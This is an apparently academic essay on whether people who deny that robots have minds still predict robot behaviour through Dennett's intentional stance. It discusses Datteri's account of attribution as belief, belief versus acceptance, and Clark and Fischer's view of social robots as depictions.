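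People who believe a robot has a mind plausibly ascribe more feelings to it. Among those who watched or met the robot Ray, people who rated its capacity to feel more highly were also more likely to say that it had a mind. But nobody asked them to predict what Ray would do, so they may never have used the feelings they ascribed to it in a prediction.

A defender of the independence claim can reply that the predictions differed because of the supposed boredom, not the belief in a mind. If the denier also supposes that the robot is bored, the two predictions will match. People can work out what a bored robot would do without thinking that it feels anything, just as viewers can work out what an angry Donald Duck will do to the chipmunks. Datteri includes this condition in the claim, holding that two people who attribute the same states to a robot, and differ only over whether those states are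 real, will predict the same behaviour, other things being equal.

The defender might also say that the believer is using the stance badly. Dennett imagines travellers who find unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet. The travellers can predict what the creatures will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, without supposing that they share any peculiarly human attitudes, hopes or pleasures. The travellers need to carry over only the ideas of rationality, perception and action. McCarthy proposed ascribing the fewest beliefs that still account for a machine's behaviour, and thought that intelligent behaviour does not require love or hate. If the robot has never slowed down, its behaviour gives no reason to ascribe boredom to it.

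Both replies are sound, but neither saves the ascription claim. Anyone who says that the boredom made the difference concedes that the believer and the denier predict different things. The rule of economy is about what people ought to ascribe, but the question is what they actually ascribe. If believing that a robot has a mind leads people to expect it to get bored, then the belief affects their predictions in any ordinary sense, even though the belief itself is not part of the calculation.

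Whether the believer or the denier predicts better depends on the robot. The denier would presumably be right about the twentieth trip with most robots. But a designer could make a robot that slows down and complains after repeated requests. The believer would then be right, and so would any denier who knew the robot was designed that way.

Believers and deniers can also make the same wrong prediction. Thellman and Ziemke describe a busy street with one robot that can detect objects behind walls and another that cannot see through glass. They suspect that people start from what they could see themselves and then adjust for the robot. If the kitchen robot could detect the cup through a cupboard door, it would go straight to the right-hand cupboard, but everyone who assumed that it sees as people do would have predicted the left. Believers might make this mistake more often, since they may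 imagine a more human mind, but knowing about the sensor would help either group more than changing their belief about whether the robot has a mind.

### Thermostats and chess computers

Whether belief affects people's readiness to take the intentional stance probably depends on how else they could predict the behaviour. They hardly need the stance to predict a thermostat. McCarthy describes one that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribes only three beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK.

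McCarthy admits that the example is partly a provocation. A heating engineer who found the idea silly would make the same predictions as McCarthy, but this gives little support to the independence claim, because the engineer would make them from the design stance. McCarthy sees a modest benefit in ascribing beliefs to thermostats, since the same three beliefs fit all of them even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms.

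Describing a machine as having beliefs can also help people find a fault in it. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were too cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, but a stuck valve was preventing the system from turning off the hot water.

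The chess computer is at the other extreme. Dennett remarks that one can always refuse to take the intentional stance toward it and "accept its checkmates". A player who refused because machines have no minds would be a counterexample to the readiness claim, but would lose many games. Dennett evidently expected few players to refuse. Players have no other workable way to predict the machine, so they are under pressure to take the stance whether or not they believe it has a mind.

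The stance has limits even with chess computers. Dennett notes that it may fail if the person is worse than the machine at finding the best move. Today's chess programs are far stronger than any human player, so an opponent can often be surer that the program will win than of what it will play next. McCarthy also thought Dennett credited the programs of the 1970s with too much. They had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and could not represent, for instance, the thought that pressure on a weak pawn might cramp Black's position. A player who ascribed such thoughts to them would have expected plans they could not form. Dennett and McCarthy agreed that ascribing beliefs to these machines was useful, and their disagreement about which beliefs to ascribe had nothing to do with whether the beliefs were real.

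Papagni and Koeszegi (2021), in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance*, treat everyday robots and virtual agents as similar to the chess computer. They argue that non-experts' only viable way to understand and predict such agents in social settings is to treat them as if they had intentions, and that it is best to set aside whether those intentions are real. If they are right, non-experts who deny that robots have minds have no alternative to the stance, and the readiness claim holds for them.

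But "only" seems too strong. The owners of Roberto, the lawnmower, can predict where it will turn from what they know about the boundary wire. Someone whose robot vacuum cleaner has started at nine every morning for a month can expect it to start at nine tomorrow without knowing its goals or its design. Where people have more than one way to predict what a robot will do, being convinced that it is just a machine could easily affect which one they choose.

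The readiness claim also has consequences for Papagni and Koeszegi's recommendation to tell users what kind of thing an artificial agent is before they interact with it. If learning that a robot has no genuine mental states stopped people from using such states to predict its behaviour, this advice would take away the strategy that Papagni and Koeszegi think users need.

Dennett used examples about animals to argue that people who deny that something has a mind can still take the intentional stance towards it. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, even the most sceptical observer can predict which way it will go. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner banned beliefs and desires from psychological theory, but Dennett argued that they could hardly have designed their experiments without expecting a hungry rat to want food and to do what it believed would produce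 some. This argument rests on informal observation, not a study. The behaviourists may not have denied that rats have desires, since a psychologist can keep desires out of a theory and still privately believe that rats have them.

### The assumption of rationality

None of the four claims covers R, the assumption about how a robot gets from its beliefs and goals to an action. Dennett thought we cannot predict anything without assuming rationality. Someone who ascribes to the robot a belief that the cup is on the left, but allows that it may act irrationally on that belief, cannot predict which cupboard it will open. Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that researchers have neglected this half of the intentional stance. They have mostly measured whether people ascribe mental states to robots, and have not asked whether people expect robots to act rationally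 on those states.

Two people can agree on a robot's mental states and disagree about how those states lead to behaviour. In Datteri's example, two observers of a robot vacuum cleaner agree that it believes its battery is low and the docking station is in the kitchen, and that it wants to recharge. One assumes that it will do whatever is most rational. The other assumes that it follows a fixed rule that whenever it wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes the station is. Both therefore expect it to head for the kitchen. But if the second observer thinks that it also follows other rules, such as making a complete turn and stopping under certain conditions, their predictions will sometimes differ.

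People's views about robot minds could influence this assumption. Datteri imagines a pedestrian who credits a driverless car with the desire not to hurt anyone but does not count on it to stop, possibly because the pedestrian thinks that only human beings are rational. It could just as easily happen that someone who denies that robots have minds trusts the car to stop every time because it is a machine, while someone who believes they have minds allows for a lapse of attention. Two pedestrians could therefore ascribe the same desire to the car and decide differently about stepping into the road. A defender of the independence claim can correctly reply, as with boredom, that the difference lies in R and not in M, but this reply again protects only the calculation claim.

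Even two people who assume that a robot is rational may disagree about what it will do, because Dennett never defines rationality. Datteri quotes him admitting this, "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say." The missing definition doesn't matter in the cupboard example, where only one action looks sensible. But if the robot last saw the cup a week ago, in a house where people are always moving things, it might be rational to try the left-hand cupboard, ask someone, or start with whichever cupboard is nearer.

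It is also hard to tell from someone's predictions what they assume about a robot's rationality and what they assume about its beliefs. If the vacuum cleaner turned away from the kitchen, an observer could conclude that it is irrational. Or, as Datteri notes, the observer could still assume it is rational by attributing another belief to it, for instance that there is a more powerful docking station in the dining room. Dennett thought that when someone does something odd, we usually revise our assumptions about their beliefs first, supposing that they didn't hear or see something, before we question their rationality.

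Datteri's fixed rules suggest that Dennett was wrong to think prediction impossible without rationality. A predictor needs some rule connecting a robot's states to its actions, but the rule need not be rational. People predict one another even though they are often irrational, and Papagni and Koeszegi report Stich's argument that a person who acts irrationally can still have beliefs and intentions. Dennett gave a partial answer in 1971. As predictors discover more of a creature's failings, they replace the laws of logic with special rules for each subject, and end up predicting from the design stance. Datteri suggests that ordinary people may take what could be called a "mentalistic design stance", ascribing beliefs and goals to a robot but expecting them to produce its behaviour mechanically. This stance might seem especially natural to someone who argues, as many of the Swedish anti-realists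 did, that robots do not think because they are programmed.

One can also assume that a system is rational without ascribing mental states to it. Datteri describes a method called rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1991. The analyst specifies the system's goal, models only the features of the environment that the system can access, makes assumptions about its computational limits, and works out the best behaviour. A thermostat can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything. A denier who would not ascribe even make-believe beliefs to the kitchen robot could probably still predict the left-hand cupboard by this method. So deniers who make the same prediction as believers have not necessarily taken the intentional stance.

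Researchers can test whether people assume that an agent will act rationally. Datteri describes an experiment by Gergely and colleagues (1995) in which 12-month-old infants repeatedly watched a ball travel along a curved path to a target. For one group, the path curved around an obstacle. For the other, the obstacle stood behind the ball, so the detour was unnecessary. The researchers then removed the obstacle. The infants who had seen the necessary detour were more surprised when the ball took the curved path again than when it went straight, which suggests that they expected it to take the shortest route available. Datteri asks whether researchers could adapt such a task to robots. If they also asked adult participants whether robots have minds, they could find out whether those who say yes and those who say no expect robots to act equally rationally.

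## Whether one can attribute a mental state without believing in it

The believer and the denier both expected the kitchen robot to open the left-hand cupboard, but it may make no sense to say that the denier, like the believer, ascribed to it the belief that the cup was still there. If ascribing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it, someone who is sure that robots have no beliefs cannot ascribe one, however good their prediction. Datteri (2024) first circulated this objection as a preprint and published it in a journal the following year.

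### What makes an attribution true

Researchers in human-robot interaction often use the word "attribution", but Datteri found that they rarely define it. He asks what would make it true that a person attributes to a robot the belief that an object is a toy horse.

Attributing a belief to the robot seems to be different from saying that the robot has it. Researchers usually detect attributions from what people say or which sentences they tick in a questionnaire, but John can attribute a belief without doing either. It would also be strange if he stopped attributing the belief whenever he stopped talking.

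Perhaps, then, whether John attributes a mental state to the robot depends on how he treats it. Suppose he runs away, and an onlooker says he is treating the robot as if it wanted to kill him. Datteri takes this to mean that the best explanation of John's running is that he believes the robot wants to kill him. But John might attribute that desire to the robot and stand still. The proposal would also make attribution depend on whether there is a theory that best explains John's behaviour, which seems a roundabout way to settle what he was thinking.

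One of the few published definitions of mental state attribution, from a 2007 study of schizophrenia by Brüne and colleagues, describes it as a capacity to reflect on one's own and other people's mental states. John has that capacity whether he thinks the robot believes the object is a toy horse, believes it is a toy zebra or wants to kill him. So the capacity cannot be what makes one of these attributions true and the others false. Naming a narrower capacity, to reflect on the robot's belief about the toy horse, doesn't help much, because people gain and lose capacities slowly, while John may attribute one belief to the robot now and a different one in a minute.

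Datteri concludes that John attributes a state to the robot if and only if he believes that the robot is in that state. This definition also covers non-mental attributions, since attributing a transistor to the robot means believing that it has one inside. It also suits the many researchers who treat attributions as part of people's "mental models" of robots, because they clearly take these models to be more than things people say.

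This is an argument by elimination, and it leaves two candidates. One is that John attributes the belief if he would answer "a toy horse" when asked what the robot thinks the object is. John can meet this condition without saying anything. Datteri sets this candidate aside because philosophers disagree about what makes it true that someone has such a disposition, but explaining attribution in terms of belief may raise the same problem. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that to believe something is to have the right dispositions, much as to be hot-tempered is to be disposed to flare up at small provocations and cool down slowly.

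On the other account, John attributes the belief by using it to predict or explain what the robot does. This is close to Dennett's own view, and Datteri doesn't refute it. He says only that adopting a predictive strategy would be no easier to define, and leaves the matter for later. His counterexamples therefore count against equating attribution with talk or outward behaviour, but not against equating it with use in prediction. He presents his definition as a plausible starting point and invites anyone who wants to distinguish attribution from belief to propose another.

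### What follows if attributing is believing

Thellman and Ziemke wrote that a person might attribute a robot's behaviour to mental states without committing to a view on whether those states are real. Datteri asks what such a commitment would be. Philosophers have mostly discussed which things, such as atoms, a scientific theory commits its users to, and have said less about what it means to be committed. Datteri answers that the commitment is again a belief, so someone committed to the reality of the robot's belief about the cup simply believes that the robot has it. It is unclear what adding "really" or "genuinely" would change.

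With both definitions in place, the argument is short:

1. To attribute to the robot the belief that the cup is on the left is to believe that the robot has that belief.
2. To take a realist stance toward that belief is also to believe that the robot has it.
3. So anyone who attributes the belief takes a realist stance toward it.
4. Having a belief involves having a mind, so anyone who attributes the belief also believes that the robot has a mind.

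If this is right, asking whether people attribute mental states to robots is the same as asking whether they believe robots have minds. If a study found that owners attribute knowledge of the tree's location to their mower, it would also have found that they think the mower has a mind. An owner who says the mower "wants" to avoid the tree but denies that it has a mind either doesn't mean "wants" literally or holds inconsistent beliefs.

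Step 4 is the weakest, and Datteri assumes it. Many of the people who met the robot Ray seem to have understood a question about "a mind" as partly about feelings. An owner who understands the word that way could sincerely believe that the mower knows where the tree is and also deny that it has a mind. So even on Datteri's definition, researchers could not learn from a poll about robot "minds" which beliefs and goals people attribute to robots. The first three steps don't depend on how anyone understands "mind".

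Datteri's definition creates a bigger problem for the independence claim. The safest part of that claim, the calculation claim, compares two people who ascribe the same states to a robot and disagree only about whether those states are real. Under Datteri's definition no such pair exists, because a person who denies that the states are real does not ascribe them. The calculation claim, as worded, therefore applies to no one, though this does not show that belief affects prediction.

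If attributing a mental state means believing in it, then people who watch Heider and Simmel's triangles or Donald Duck without believing that the figures have minds attribute no mental states to them, whatever they say or write. Thellman and Ziemke relied on both examples and quoted the psychologist Gabriella Airenti's view that anthropomorphism does not depend on what people believe about the thing they anthropomorphise. Datteri replies that if "attribute" means "say", their point is clear and reasonable, but few researchers would defend that definition. If it means "believe", the viewers would have to both believe and not believe that the triangle is angry.

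### Why beliefs cannot be figurative

Datteri thinks it would be a confusion to reply that the viewers do believe the triangle is angry, but only in a figurative sense. People can mean a sentence figuratively, but it is not clear what it would be to believe something figuratively.

Fussell and colleagues used the sentence "my surgeon is a butcher" as an example in their 2008 study of how people talk about robots. Someone who says it probably means that the surgeon is careless with a knife. The speaker literally believes that the surgeon is careless, and does not believe that the surgeon sells meat. Figurative speech is possible because a speaker can use a sentence to convey something other than what the words mean. A belief is just what a person takes to be true, not something they use to convey a meaning. So if an owner says figuratively that the mower "thinks" the path is lawn, the remark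 expresses some other belief that the owner holds literally, perhaps that the mower's sensor cannot tell gravel from grass, or that the mower thinks so in a story the family tells about it.

Datteri seems right about this, and it makes what people say about robots hard to interpret. Fussell and colleagues pointed out that reaction times alone could not show whether their participants literally believed that robots have feelings and attitudes, because people can judge a metaphor as quickly as a literal statement.

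But the argument rules out only figurative belief. A person can take a statement quite literally and reason from it without believing it.

### Assuming without believing

To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, a mathematician begins by assuming that it is one, a/b, in its lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a must be even. Writing a as 2c gives b² = 2c², so b must be even too, which contradicts a/b being in its lowest terms. The mathematician never believed that the square root of 2 was a fraction, but the assumption is still literal, because each step of the proof depends on its literal meaning.

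Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. L. Jonathan Cohen defined it as "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" something as a premise (quoted in Soter, *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*), and belief as a disposition to feel that something is true. Robert Stalnaker uses "acceptance" more broadly, for any way of treating a proposition as true, including assuming and presupposing it. On either account, people can accept what they do not believe. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) gives the example of scientists who accept Newtonian mechanics for many purposes while knowing that it is only an approximation.

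People cannot make themselves believe something just because it would be useful, but they can decide to accept it, and they can accept it in one setting and not in another. In Soter's example, a lawyer who believes that her client is guilty accepts in court that he is innocent, and drops the assumption at brunch with friends. Belief does not vary in this way. Nobody believes on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. A person can also believe something without accepting it. Datteri imagines that John sees a dog in his living room and cannot help believing that it is there, but accepts his doctor's word that he is hallucinating and goes to hospital.

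Datteri uses this distinction to explain instrumentalism, which he defines as deciding to assume that a robot has certain mental states in order to predict or explain its behaviour. He doesn't count instrumentalism as a folk-ontological stance, because those stances consist of beliefs, and a person can decide to make this assumption whatever they believe about robots. An agnostic who makes it need not form any belief about the robot's mind. So on Datteri's definition, they don't have to attribute a mental state to the robot, however accurately or for however long they predict its behaviour this way.

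### The independence claim restated

A defender of the independence claim can save it by extending it to acceptance. The revised claim is that someone who merely accepts that a robot has certain beliefs and goals will predict the same behaviour as someone who believes it, provided they agree about the robot's rationality and its situation. The denier in the kitchen was already accepting such premises. In the function given earlier, B and G would stand for the beliefs and goals that a person either believes or accepts that the robot has. The calculation is unchanged, because a premise has the same consequences whether or not anyone believes it.

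Datteri's argument does not count against this version, which is also closer to Dennett's view. As Datteri reads him, Dennett holds that the observer treats the robot only as if it had beliefs.

The mathematician ends the proof by rejecting the assumption, whereas the denier ends with a real belief about what the robot will do and may act on it, for example by moving a chair away from the left-hand cupboard. Premises that one thinks false are not by themselves a reason to believe a conclusion, so the denier must also believe that predictions made in this way tend to come true of this robot, as an engineer trusts Newton's laws for bridges. The denier can get that belief from experience with a familiar robot, but might hesitate with a new one where the believer would not. The two would then differ in readiness, but the restated calculation claim would still hold.

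Under the restatement, people who predict a robot's behaviour by accepting that it has a mind, without believing it, no longer count as attributing a mind to it. Finding that owners predict what their robot mowers will do by assuming the mowers have goals would not show that the owners attribute goals to them. Likewise, the plentiful evidence that people take the intentional stance toward robots would be evidence of attribution only for people who believe the robots have the mental states in question, and researchers have rarely checked who believes this.

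Acceptance suits a chess player who decides to treat the computer as wanting to win, but it suits Heider and Simmel's first group of viewers less well. Nearly all of them described living beings without any prompting, and they hardly seem to have adopted a policy. Datteri allows that the decision may be only "more or less conscious", but an impression that just comes to someone is not a decision. If people usually see robots the way those viewers saw triangles, the restated claim will cover fewer predictions than Thellman and Ziemke had in mind.

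Accepting something that one disbelieves may also take effort. Soter argues that a person must stop the belief from having its usual effects on reasoning and action, and that people do this with the same mental mechanisms they use to control their emotional reactions. If that applies to robots, deniers might predict more slowly than believers, or stop using the assumption when they are tired or in a hurry. But it may not apply, because the lawyer's belief in her client's guilt conflicts with nearly everything she has to say in court, whereas a belief that robots have no minds gives no reason to predict one cupboard over the other. Soter's evidence comes from research on emotion, and nobody seems to have looked for such an effect in people predicting what robots will do.

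### Telling belief from acceptance

The Swedish pilot study treated answers that stayed the same after a period of reflection as a rough sign of belief. Thellman and colleagues reasoned that people adjust what they accept to stay consistent, but do not usually revise their beliefs through reasoning.

Stability is a weak sign of belief, however. Soter describes the two attitudes in almost the opposite way, with beliefs changing automatically in response to evidence and acceptances resting on practical reasons that the evidence need not affect. The lawyer can go on accepting her client's innocence through a day of damaging testimony. On that view, an answer that never changes could equally be an acceptance. The pilot could not have distinguished the two, because respondents considered general claims about thinking, which gave them little new evidence about robots. Nineteen of the 20 agnostics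 also kept their answer, but repeating "I don't know" does not show that someone has a belief about whether robots can think.

A bigger problem with using the result to assess the independence claim is that the questionnaire asked what robots are like in general and gave respondents nothing to predict. If friends asked the lawyer at brunch, she would always say that her client is guilty, and they would learn nothing about what she accepts in court. Similarly, someone may firmly believe that robots cannot think and still assume, when one comes down a hospital corridor, that it wants to get past. It might be more revealing to ask people once the robot has gone. Someone who believed that it wanted to get past should still think so, while someone who only assumed it no longer needs the assumption.

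Some people may be between believing and not believing that a robot has mental states. Peters takes from Schwitzgebel the idea of an "in-between belief", where it is wrong to say that a person believes something and also wrong to say that they don't. Peters's example is a user who sincerely says that chatbots are conscious but who, in a test of quick associations, links them with words such as "unaware". The lawnmower's owner could be the reverse case if they deny that the mower wants anything but are always ready to explain and predict its behaviour by what it wants. If belief is a cluster of dispositions, this owner has some of them and lacks others. Dividing such people into believers and deniers would then be too crude, as would Datteri's definition, which requires a yes or a no.

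### How much of this is about a word

Much of the dispute is about what the word "attribution" means. Peters makes the opposite choice to Datteri and uses it only for the outward expression, whatever attitude lies behind it. Peters counts ten attitudes that could lie behind the statement that a chatbot is conscious, and several involve no belief. For instance, the company behind the chatbot Replika markets it as a friend that "cares" but says on a help page that it is not sentient. By Peters's definition, it is common to attribute a mental state without believing in it.

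The three meanings of the word give different verdicts on the same owners:

| What the owner does | Attributing is saying | Attributing is believing | Attributing is predicting from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says as a joke that the mower "wants" to avoid the tree | Yes | No | No |
| Silently assumes that it wants to, in order to predict its path, but does not believe it | No | No | Yes |
| Silently believes that it wants to, but predicts nothing | No | Yes | No |

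People who prefer different columns can agree about everything these owners say, believe and expect.

Datteri himself does not always treat attributing a mental state as believing in it. In the 2026 paper on rationality, he writes that, within Dennett's framework, attributing a belief to a robot does not imply believing that the robot has it. He also discusses the InStance test, a questionnaire in which people choose between mentalistic and non-mentalistic descriptions of a robot in photographs, and says that their choices may reflect either "instrumental attributions" or real beliefs. By his earlier definition, a merely instrumental attribution is impossible. The Swedish pilot study, which Datteri wrote with Thellman, Ziemke and Bergsten, has the same tension. It adopts his definition, but its introduction treats beliefs about whether the attributed states are real as often accompanying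 an attribution, and gives the example of Donald Duck, to whom people attribute mental states that they take to be unreal.

So both sides appear to agree that people can reason from mental states they don't believe in. Datteri adds that the InStance test's failure to separate the two attitudes is a problem only when the distinction matters to the research question, which he thinks is rare. It does matter to the independence claim. People who deny that robots have minds can still assume that a robot thinks the cup is on the left. Whatever one calls that assumption, it is an empirical question whether they predict the robot's behaviour as readily, and as well, as people who believe the robot has such thoughts.

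## Denial, agnosticism and make-believe

People who say that a robot wants or believes something, but don't think it has wants or beliefs, must mean something else. Datteri uses one example to work out what they could mean. A man called John watches Nao, a small humanoid robot, examine a piece of fruit, and says that Nao believes this is an apple. If John is a realist, he means this literally. Datteri describes four other positions John might hold, and takes their names from debates in the philosophy of science.

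### What John might mean

John may believe that Nao has no such belief. Datteri calls this eliminativism, which is the anti-realist stance applied to one belief. But this doesn't explain why John said the sentence. He might have wanted to influence what a bystander thought. More probably he was speaking figuratively, and the sentence expresses some other belief of his.

If John is a robotics engineer, that other belief may be about Nao's software. Nao's object-detection program can output "apple" or "banana". John thinks that it output "apple", which makes it reasonable to say that Nao believes this is an apple and unreasonable to say that it believes this is a banana. If anyone challenged him, he could show them the program's log. Datteri calls this position reductionism. The name is slightly confusing, because reductionists about the mind usually think that beliefs are real and consist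 of physical or computational states, whereas Datteri's reductionist thinks that Nao's state is not a belief. Someone who thought that the output was itself a belief, as McCarthy thought of the states of thermostats, would be a realist.

John may instead be playing with a child, Anne, and they have made up a story in which Nao is their friend. His sentence is then short for "in our story, Nao believes that this is an apple". Similarly, people say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without adding "in Conan Doyle's stories". Datteri calls this fictionalism. John would defend the sentence by appealing to the story he and Anne made up.

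An agnostic John has no belief either way. Saying "I don't know" isn't enough to make him agnostic in Datteri's sense, since people can say that even when they have a belief. An agnostic John could still accept the sentence without believing it, and defend it by pointing out that it helps him predict where Nao will put the fruit.

Some of these positions are compatible. John can be a reductionist or a fictionalist whether he denies that Nao has the belief or is agnostic about it. He can also take different positions on different mental states. He might be a realist about whether Nao believes it is raining but an agnostic about whether it believes that the sun is at the centre of the universe. The Swedish questionnaire offered only realism, anti-realism and agnosticism, so it could not show which of its many anti-realists were reductionists and which were fictionalists.

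| John's position | How he would defend the sentence | What would make him take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Nao does believe it | Signs that Nao takes the fruit for something else |
| Reductionist | The detector's output is "apple" | A log that reads "banana" |
| Fictionalist | It is true in the story | A change in the story |
| Agnostic who assumes it in order to predict | It gives the right predictions | Predictions that fail |

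Asking whether Nao *really* believes it may not tell these speakers apart. The realist should say yes and the others should not, but someone absorbed in a story may also say yes, speaking from within the story, as a reader might insist that Holmes really lived in Baker Street and not in Oxford Street.

Changing one thing at a time would be more revealing. Suppose Nao says "apple" aloud but the log shows "banana". A reductionist would withdraw the sentence, but a fictionalist need not. Now suppose the log shows "apple" but Anne announces that Nao is only pretending to think so, to tease them. In this case only the fictionalist would withdraw the sentence. Neither change would distinguish the reductionist from a realist who thinks that Nao's beliefs depend on its detector, so the direct question is still the best evidence for telling those two apart. Nobody seems to have tested real speakers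 this way.

### Robots as puppets

Clark and Fischer (2023) give the most detailed make-believe account in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. They ask how people can greet, chat with and hug a robot they know is a machine. They argue that people take a social robot as a depiction of someone, not as an actual agent, just as they do a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy.

Clark and Fischer explain depictions with Michelangelo's *David*. A visitor to the gallery in Florence can attend to a block of Carrara marble, a statue of a man, or the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath. They call these the base scene, the depiction proper and the scene depicted. The parts correspond, so a certain piece of marble is the statue's right hand, which stands for David's. Visitors can switch between the three without confusion, and they know which features to ignore, such as pigeon droppings.

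Clark and Fischer think that a robot, like a puppet, brings a character into the room, whereas a statue takes viewers in imagination to another place and time. When a man called Ben kicks a ball about with Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, the machine moves its foot and sends the ball towards him. Ben uses what he sees to imagine a character, also called Asimo, who is passing him the ball. He gets absorbed in the game with the character while still knowing that a machine is moving the ball, much as an audience is horrified when Hamlet kills Polonius but doesn't call for help because they know the actor is unhurt.

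Clark and Fischer's main example is an encounter between three Danes and Smooth, a robot that serves drinks and speaks English. One of the Danes, whom they call Beth, took a glass of water. When Smooth said "Cheers!", she raised the glass and said "Cheers" back, although Smooth has no arms and could not drink with her. Then she spoke to her friends in Danish in front of it, which would have been very rude in front of a person. Her friends never answered the robot.

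Some people don't play along with robots. When the robot dog Aibo greeted participants who were about to guide it along a route, some asked how it was, but one paused for two seconds and then told it to go straight. In a study of children and teenagers, 97% returned a robot's greeting, compared with 78% of people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40% in a laboratory study of a robotic wheelchair.

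These observations show that people can switch between treating a robot socially and treating it as equipment, and that some never treat it socially. They are weaker evidence that people imagine a character, because someone who took Smooth for a real but very limited agent might also toast it and then ignore it. Petersen and Almor remark that anyone who has worked in the service industry has had customers treat them as machinery.

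### What the critics said

Petersen and Almor made this point in one of the 29 commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with the article. In another, Malle and Zhao (2023) distinguished Clark and Fischer's philosophical claim that robots are depictions from their psychological claim that people take them to be depictions. Malle and Zhao accept that most current social robots are only depictions, but think that people often credit these robots with more autonomy than they have.

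Many people may mistakenly believe that robots act by themselves, rather than pretending that they do. Caruana and Cross observe that a puppet has visible strings and a dummy has a ventriloquist beside it, whereas a robot's controls are hidden. In many experiments a hidden operator controls the robot, and the method depends on participants believing that it acts by itself. Participants who are fooled know that the robot is a machine, but they really think it decides what to say.

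Johanna Seibt has argued that human-robot interactions cannot be treated as fictional social interactions. In her commentary, she objected to the assumption that people "always and only" experience social robots as depictions. Orgs and Cross likewise argue that the robot Smooth actually offers a drink rather than depicting a waiter who offers one. They compare it to the performance artist Marina Abramović, who sat at a table in a gallery and met visitors one at a time, without playing the part of someone who meets people.

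Beth drank real water, but Clark and Fischer had already said that a depicted character can do real things with real objects, and that a skilful enough Asimo could play in a real football match. So the critics need to show that the social part of the exchange was also real, meaning that someone offered Beth the water. Realists and fictionalists disagree about whether Smooth counts as someone, and calling the exchange genuine doesn't settle that disagreement.

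In *On depicting social agents*, their reply to the commentaries, Clark and Fischer (2023) argue that saying people see robots "as" real social agents implies that robots are not real ones, and so concedes that they are depictions. This is a poor argument, because the psychological claim is about what people take robots to be, and facts about the robots can't establish it. A museum visitor who asks a waxwork attendant for directions, for example, sees a depiction as a real attendant without taking it for a depiction. Clark and Fischer also object to the phrase "mere depictions", arguing that nobody would call *King Lear* a mere depiction. That may be a fair objection to some of the critics, but it doesn't answer Seibt's "always and only".

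Petersen and Almor's strongest example is a driver who begs or scolds a car that won't start. The car depicts nobody, so something other than depiction must explain the begging, and they suspect the same thing explains how people behave with robots. Clark and Fischer answer that the driver is not having a social interaction, because the car just sits there and the two don't coordinate. Ziemke and Thellman use the example of a pedestrian who wonders whether a driverless car has seen them to argue that people interact with the machine in front of them, not with an imagined character. Clark and Fischer say much the same about this example as about the driver.

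This answer defends the account by limiting what it covers. The owners who say their lawnmower wants to avoid the tree are not coordinating with it either, and its makers presumably didn't design it to portray anyone. Even if Clark and Fischer are right about Smooth, they have not explained most everyday talk about what lawnmowers, vacuum cleaners and cars want. Make-believe fits the pedestrian especially badly, because someone who asks whether the car has seen them needs an answer about the car itself.

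Bartneck complained that the account has so many parts, so loosely related, that nobody could test it. That is a little harsh, because Clark and Fischer do make a testable prediction about one case. If a forklift truck hit Ben, a witness called Amy would rush to help, but if it hit Asimo, she would take her time and contact the owner. Blatter and Weber-Guskar doubt this. They argue that emotions about fictional characters seldom move people to act, yet soldiers have risked their lives to save the robots they work with. Clark and Fischer reply that fiction sometimes makes people act, and that Clark himself shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television. But Clark is in no danger when he shouts at a television, and it is hard to describe a soldier who risks his life for a robot as playing.

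A different worry is that the account may fit people as well as robots. *Who's there?*, another of the commentaries, argues that people too have limited social abilities, and that all social interaction involves depicting roles. If that is right, a robot receptionist and a human one both depict a receptionist, so depiction cannot be what makes people's attitude to robots special.

### Switching stances

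Veit and Browning offer a simpler answer to the same puzzle: people switch between the design stance and the intentional stance. Beth might have answered the toast because she took Smooth to be trying to be friendly, and then talked as if it weren't there because she assumed that nobody had designed it to mind being ignored.

Clark and Fischer see merit in both stances, and suggest that the intentional stance applies to the character and the design stance to the physical robot. But they object that a person can adopt a stance alone, whereas interpreting a depiction means working out what its makers wanted people to imagine. Prediction doesn't seem to require this, although interpreting a puppet does. John could predict which bowl Nao will put the apple in without knowing what its makers wanted him to imagine.

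Veit and Browning's switching account explains when people ascribe mental states to a robot, but not what they believe while doing so. A realist, an agnostic and a fictionalist could all switch at the same moments. The account is therefore compatible with the make-believe view, and Veit and Browning present it as a way of understanding robots as interactive depictions.

### Make-believe with chatbots

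Philosophers have developed similar views of chatbots. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) describe people's interactions with AI as an elaborate pretence in which the artificial agent has a life of its own, and ask what people imagine it doing when they are not looking.

Tom Roberts takes this further in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026). He first challenges realists, who treat fluent language as evidence of a mind, to explain how a digital system could have perceptions, emotions and bodily feelings that seem to depend on a living body. He then argues that people who deny that chatbots have minds can consistently imagine that they do. Unlike a novel, this kind of fiction is interactive: the chatbot responds to the user, who helps to make up the story and is also a character in it. It also mixes the imaginary with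 the real, as when a chatbot gives its opinion of the day's news.

According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, Roberts thinks make-believe explains why people who are fond of a chatbot have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off. That is possible, but a realist who thought that chatbots have beliefs but cannot suffer might also have few qualms. The explanation also doesn't show that the pretence is harmless. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that worries about emotional dependency and exploitation remain even if users are engaging in something like interactive fiction.

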